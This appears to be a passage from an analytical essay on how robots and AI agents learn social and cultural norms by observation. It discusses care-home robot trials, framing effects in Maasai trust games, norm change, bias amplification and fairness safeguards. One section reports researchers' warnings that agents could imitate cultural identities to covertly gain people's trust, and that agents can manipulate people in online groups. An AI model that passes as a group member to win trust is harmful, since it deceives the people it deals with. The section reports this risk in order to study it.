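Only 33 residents completed the trial, three of them Japanese. They rated their emotional wellbeing out of 100 and the robot's cultural competence out of 28:

| Group | Residents | Wellbeing before | Wellbeing after | Competence, week 1 | Competence, week 2 |
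|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with cultural profile | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 | 20.8 | 22.4 |
| Generic robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| No robot | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 | – | – |

Residents with the culturally informed robot did significantly better on wellbeing than those with no robot (p = 0.019). Most of that difference comes from a steep fall in wellbeing among the ten residents with no robot, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been disappointed to miss out. Of the 12 health measures, only wellbeing differed significantly in this comparison.

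The comparison between the two robots is more relevant, but the evidence for a difference is weak. Residents rated the informed robot as slightly more competent, but the gap was little more than one point in either week, while ratings within each group typically varied by three to five. For overall mental health, the paper's text reports a nearly significant difference between the robots (p = 0.065), but a table gives the same figures for the comparison with no robot. Even a clear difference would not have shown that the cultural profile was responsible, because the informed robot also had more to talk about and generalised from what it heard.

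The design is still sensible. Like a hierarchical model, it starts with a guess based on the group and relies on it less as evidence about the person builds up. The generic robot's ratings also rose in the second week, which fits the idea that a poor first guess matters less once a robot has learned about somebody. But residents may just have become better at using it. The robots also learned residents' tastes by asking, so the study did not test whether they could learn a care home's rules by watching.

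### The same people under a different norm

A robot that knows a community well can still apply the wrong norm, because people decide which norm applies partly by how they interpret the situation. Cronk (2007), in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, showed people doing this in a study of 100 Maasai men in Kenya, who played in pairs. Both men in a pair started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first could give some of his to the second, and Cronk tripled whatever he gave. The second could then return as much as he liked from his total, which would be 220 shillings if the first had given 40.

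In half of the 50 games, Cronk's assistant added one sentence to the instructions: "This is an osotua game." *Osotua* literally means "umbilical cord", but the Maasai also use it for a lasting bond between people who help each other in need. Partners ask only for what they need, give no more than that, and don't keep track of who has given what.

| | No framing | Osotua framing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of his stake the first man gave | 38.0% | 30.8% |
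| Amount he expected back | 89.6 shillings | 64.0 shillings |
| Share of his total the second man returned | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The men gave less when Cronk invoked osotua, a bond of mutual help. He argues that they did so because osotua calls for restraint, not because they trusted each other less. The returns support him. Without the osotua framing, the share that the second man returned was almost unrelated to how much he had received. When the framing was used, men who had received less returned a larger share, as if a small gift suggested that the giver was in need.

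The statistical evidence is modest. Cronk used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, and even so the difference in the first men's gifts was not significant. The first 25 men to arrive each day played without the framing and the next 25 with it, so the two groups may have differed in some other way. But framing also had an effect in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, where Gerkey (2013), in *Cooperation in context*, studied people who fish and herd in post-Soviet collectives. When he described a game about contributing to a common fund in terms of those collectives, it changed the relationship between what people gave and what they expected of others.

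An IRL agent that watched only the unframed games would have learned a reward function that mispredicted the same Maasai men's behavior minutes later. It would also need to represent what kind of exchange the players think they are in, who is involved, and what is being exchanged. Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) found that sharing among Kenyan Maasai depended on both social distance and the resource, which makes it doubtful that a value learned from onions will hold for money, even within one community.

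Cronk also expects people's behaviour to match what they say more closely when a norm coordinates them with each other, as osotua does, than when each family can act alone. The Maasai he studied, for example, say they prefer sons but take better care of their daughters. If he is right, watching a community will reveal how it queues more reliably than what it believes about raising children.

### Mixed communities and migrants

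Many people belong to more than one community. Fifteen residents in the CARESSES trial identified as Indian but lived in English care homes. The researchers sensibly used the culture each resident chose, but each resident could have only one profile. A woman who moved from India decades ago may like to be greeted with a namaste in her own room but, like the other residents, expect everyone to queue for lunch.

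A robot that is unsure whether to bow or shake hands should keep both possibilities open, choose the likelier one and watch how the person responds. Averaging her two cultures would not help, because the robot might then make half a bow with one hand out. The setting can also indicate which norm applies, much as the word "osotua" did.

Members of the same group may also differ from one another. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust* (Lightner and Hagen, 2021) reports this association among Maasai herders in Tanzania, using stories about advice on livestock. A single profile of "the Maasai" would therefore fit some herders better than others. Groups that live together may also have rules for dealing with each other that neither uses among its own members. In the Congolese villages that Lew-Levy and colleagues studied, children had to learn how to share both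 within their own group and with the other group. A robot could not work out the rule for sharing between groups by averaging what each group does on its own.

### When a norm changes after training

A robot that has learned a norm well may be slow to notice when the norm changes. Suppose the robot has seen 1,000 pairs pass in a corridor, 900 of them on the right. The home then changes the system, and 90% now pass on the left. If the robot gives every observation equal weight, it will need about 1,000 more observations before it expects people to pass on the left.

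The robot could instead give older observations less weight, as Sarathy and colleagues' formula does. If each new observation gets 5% of the weight, the robot will switch after about 14 observations. But its estimate of the share of people who pass on the right will be less stable, typically off by about 5 percentage points even when nothing changes, because it rests on only the last few dozen pairs.

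A third option is to treat a change as a hypothesis. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the custom having just reversed, and then sees four pairs in a row pass on the left. This is 6,561 times as likely if the custom has reversed as if it hasn't (0.9⁴/0.1⁴), so the robot should now be about 87% sure of the change. This calculation assumes that the four pairs act independently. If they were all avoiding a wet patch on the floor, the robot would mistake a temporary detour for a new norm.

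Current tests of language models do not examine this ability. *NormGym* leaves changing norms to future work. A future test could switch the norm halfway through and count the steps until the newcomer notices. Even the stronger models might well miss the change, since their beliefs levelled off early. Liu and colleagues' learners never delete notes from memory, and they look up notes by how similar the setting is, not by how recent the notes are. A note about an old custom could therefore keep turning up beside notes about the new one.

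Some norms are also more likely to change than others, and a robot that had worked in many homes could learn which ones. For example, people may pass each other on the same side for decades, while a rule about who sits where may last only until a resident moves out.

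## Which observed norms an agent should adopt

Suppose a care robot takes over serving lunch to residents. It has watched the staff for a month and learned that they serve men first. Nobody complains about this. The robot has learned the norm correctly, but whether it should follow it depends on who is entitled to set the robot's rules, and within what limits.

### The case for fitting in

The researchers who trained agents on Latino and White players oppose a single code for all cultures. "We shouldn't hard code a universal set of values into AI systems," Rajesh Rao told the University of Washington (2025), because many cultures have their own. He suggests that a company could fine-tune its model on a culture's values before releasing it there. Andrew Meltzoff told Joseph that most AI learns from North American and European data. An AI system that ignores local norms therefore still follows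 some culture's norms, and Meltzoff said that people elsewhere can find it disconcerting when its advice clashes with their values. Joseph gives the example of teachers in Seattle and East Asia who ask how to get on better with their students. They will probably get similar answers, although their students expect different things of a teacher.

Leibo and colleagues (2024) question the search for shared values. They argue that societies contain disagreements that discussion cannot resolve, and that laws, courts and a shared sense of what is appropriate hold these societies together anyway. If so, building one set of values into every machine may impose one group's values on everyone else. They would prefer many AI systems, each of which a community of users can customise.

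In her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield says people can cooperate because they share judgements about what is acceptable and expect others to enforce them. She thinks people could learn the norms of any human community, and she wants machines to have the same normative competence. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell add that even laws depend on ordinary people penalising those who break them. If AI agents take over much of the world's buying and hiring but overlook violations, everyone else has less reason to comply. They therefore want agents to help with enforcement, for instance by refusing to deal with a firm that breaks the law.

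### Common but wrong

An agent that adopts whatever is common will adopt some things that are wrong. Leibo and colleagues concede this, and give slavery as an example of something people once considered appropriate. They also cite research finding that women volunteered for useful but unrewarding tasks at work more often than men, were asked to do them more often, and agreed more often when asked.

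The Knight essay offers a partial reply in Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imaginary fair-minded observer who judges our conduct by the community's standards. Someone guided by this observer avoids whatever deserves blame, even if nobody would blame them. A robot with an equivalent might notice that the care home's serving order breaks its promise to treat residents equally. But because the observer uses the community's standards, it helps only where a community's principles are better than its habits. It would have been little help in a community whose principles and habits both supported slavery.

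Hadfield also replies that norms should change through human institutions. When an audience member asked whether AI agents should be allowed to change norms, she said that people have to decide this together. Institutions do correct themselves. The essay's example is that businesses must now serve customers of all races, which they once did not have to do. An agent that followed the institutions would have changed with them, but it would also have turned customers away until the law changed. Some human shopkeepers would have refused to do that. Leibo and colleagues (2026) say that people do not simply conform. If agents that always conform replace many of the people who would refuse, bad norms may last longer.

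### How observation teaches prejudice

Children can acquire racial biases by watching adults, and Oliveira and colleagues warn that agents like theirs could learn a group's stereotypes and discrimination the same way. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) make this argument in *From Learning to Relearning* about robots that learn to move among people by imitating them. Learning algorithms rely on whatever features make a task easier, and these may be linked to race, age or gender. If pedestrians keep farther away from some people than from others, a robot that imitates them will too.

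An agent can also amplify a bias it observes. Suppose an office assistant has to find someone to take minutes and has learned that women agree 75% of the time and men 50%. If it asked men and women equally often, women would take the minutes 60% of the time. If it tries to avoid refusals, it will ask women whenever it can, and they will take the minutes nearly every time.

Oliveira and colleagues reply that designers can still filter what such an agent learns and does. But a filter cannot simply remove every difference between groups. Hurtado and colleagues point out that some unequal treatment is desirable because it respects people's different needs. For example, there is a good reason for a robot to serve residents with diabetes first. Somebody has to decide which differences are unjust, because the recordings do not show this.

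### One lunch trolley for everyone

Tuning an agent to a culture can repeat, on a smaller scale, the problem Rao and Meltzoff want to solve. Suppose 16 of the 20 residents grew up with the custom of serving men first and the other four dislike it. If those four go along with it to avoid a fuss, the robot will count their silence as more evidence for the norm.

Customisation solves this for a writing assistant, because each group can have its own version, but not for a lunch trolley that everyone shares. Leibo and colleagues accept that any decision about a shared system creates winners and losers, and say that a society has to keep the losers engaged.

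The Knight essay relies on wider law to protect people within a group. In the United States, a religious community may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not physically abuse children or break federal anti-discrimination law. Such limits protect minorities from the worst treatment, but not from many lawful slights. It also helps if people can leave a group whose norms they dislike, but leaving is difficult for a frail care home resident.

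### People who do not want a machine to sound like them

Members of a group may object to an agent adopting one of their habits, even when the habit is harmless and the agent has learned it correctly. Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Participants watched short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a watch. They could accept suggestions from two simulated assistants, one using standard American English and the other using the participant's own way of speaking.

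The speakers of African American English trusted the standard assistant more, accepted its suggestions more often and preferred it overall. The differences in trust and reliance were small (0.19 and 0.12 standard deviations). The speakers of Queer slang had no clear preference. They felt more connected to the assistant that used slang, but also found it more frustrating. One participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!", while others felt mocked. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant among the speakers of Queer slang (p = 0.09).

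Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans what they would want in seven situations. They most often wanted either mainstream English or a setting that let them switch. They were more open to African American English in casual situations than in formal ones. The option closest to learning by observation, in which the system detects how a user speaks and adapts to it, was more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere.

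As with personal space, what members do among themselves is therefore a poor guide to what they want from a machine.

### Four places to intervene

Suppose the care home's managers decide that the robot should not favour men. Oliveira and colleagues suggest filtering what a robot learns from, though they did not build or test any filters. The managers could remove every lunch at which staff served the men first, but if staff always did so, no recordings would be left. They might instead delete the residents' sex from the data. But if six of the eight men share a table, like the men's table at Cedar-Home, the robot could still learn to serve that table first and everyone else in random order. At one plate a minute, the men would wait 6 minutes on average and the women 13.5.

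The managers could also inspect the reward function, which Oliveira and colleagues suggest doing regularly and whenever someone reports a problem. A high value on "resident is a man" would reveal the norm immediately, but a high value on "sits at the window table" would look harmless. The researchers did not test whether people could spot a biased agent this way.

A third safeguard limits what the robot does, whatever it has learned. The managers could set a rule, based on law or residents' rights, that men and women must wait equally long on average. In the example, the gap is 7.5 minutes. A random serving order would typically produce a gap of about 2.7 minutes at a single lunch, but only about half a minute averaged over 30 lunches, so the bias would be obvious within a month. This check requires knowing which residents are men, which is the information the managers deleted earlier.

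Hurtado and colleagues propose a similar process called relearning. A robot's software would look for systematic bias in the robot's decisions, give a warning and update the model. They apply the idea to three service and care scenarios as case studies, not as trials with people. They acknowledge that social navigation has no standard measure of fairness.

Finally, the managers could ask the people affected. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) contrasts this democratic approach with leaving the decision to ethics experts. Hadfield suggests citizen juries, in which 12 ordinary people judge whether an AI system's behaviour is acceptable, though her group was still considering how to do this on a large scale. The studies by Basoah and colleagues and by Sandoval and colleagues show that asking people can prove a designer's assumptions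 wrong, but neither tested a procedure for governing an agent. Limits that protect the minority would still be needed, because a vote could go 16 to 4 for serving men first.

Researchers could compare the safeguards by training one set of agents on records with a known bias and another set on records without it. They could then measure how often each safeguard flags the biased agents and how often it wrongly flags the others.

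### Imitation as a way to win trust

An agent that fits in easily could also be useful to a fraudster. Oliveira and colleagues warn that bad actors could use agents to imitate people's cultural identities and gain their trust without them noticing, and could do this to many people at once. Wynn and colleagues also warn of deceptive conformity and manipulation in online groups.

Neither group in Basoah and colleagues' study trusted the assistant more when it used their way of speaking. This is only limited reassurance, because the participants knew the assistant was a language model. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans judge passages without saying whether a person or a model had written the endings. When the models had suitable instructions and examples, the judges found their African American English as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and neither mocking nor offensive.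 Current models are well ahead of the best ones in that study, so a hidden imitator could probably pass as a member of the group, at least in short passages. Neither study measured whether people would trust it more if it did.

Designers could distinguish between following a norm and claiming to belong. A robot that waits its turn for the lift is only following a norm, while one that adopts the local accent and mentions its childhood in the town is pretending to be a resident. An honest company could allow the first, forbid the second and have its machines say what they are. These rules would not stop someone who wants to deceive people. Oliveira and colleagues call for safeguards, without specifying them, and for research into when cultural mimicry becomes harmful. They also note that culturally attuned AI may attract more users, so companies have a legitimate commercial reason to develop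 the same ability.

### Who gets lunch first

None of these researchers discusses a home where staff serve men first, but their arguments imply different instructions for the robot:

| Position | What the robot would do |
|---|---|
| One code for all cultures, based on equal treatment | Ignore sex when choosing the order, in every home |
| Rao and Meltzoff | Serve men first if that is the local culture's practice, unless a filter blocks it |
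| Leibo and colleagues | Follow this home's custom, and a different one in the next home |
| Hadfield | Follow the custom if the law and the home's own rules allow it |
| Asking those affected | Follow the residents' decision, within limits that protect the minority |

Hadfield's answer depends on the kind of home. A care home provides a service, so if the law forbids service providers to discriminate by sex, her robot would ignore the custom. Such laws seldom apply to a family's dinner table, so there the robot would serve the grandfather first. Taken literally, the argument about enforcement also implies that the robot should show disapproval when a granddaughter takes her plate early, which few families would want. But an agent can follow a table custom without enforcing it, and the Knight essay's examples of enforcement mostly concern business and law.

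In the family home, the robot could avoid the question by putting the dishes on the table. In the care home, where some residents cannot serve themselves, it could choose a random order each day. Under the old custom, men waited 4.5 minutes on average and women 14.5. With a random order, everyone would wait 10.5 minutes on average. The total waiting time is the same, so neither order is more efficient.

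The random order is still the better starting point, because it is easier to correct. If residents of both sexes want the men to eat first, they can say so, and the robot can change the next day. A robot that starts with the men may never find out that the women mind, because they were already quietly putting up with the custom when the robot began watching.
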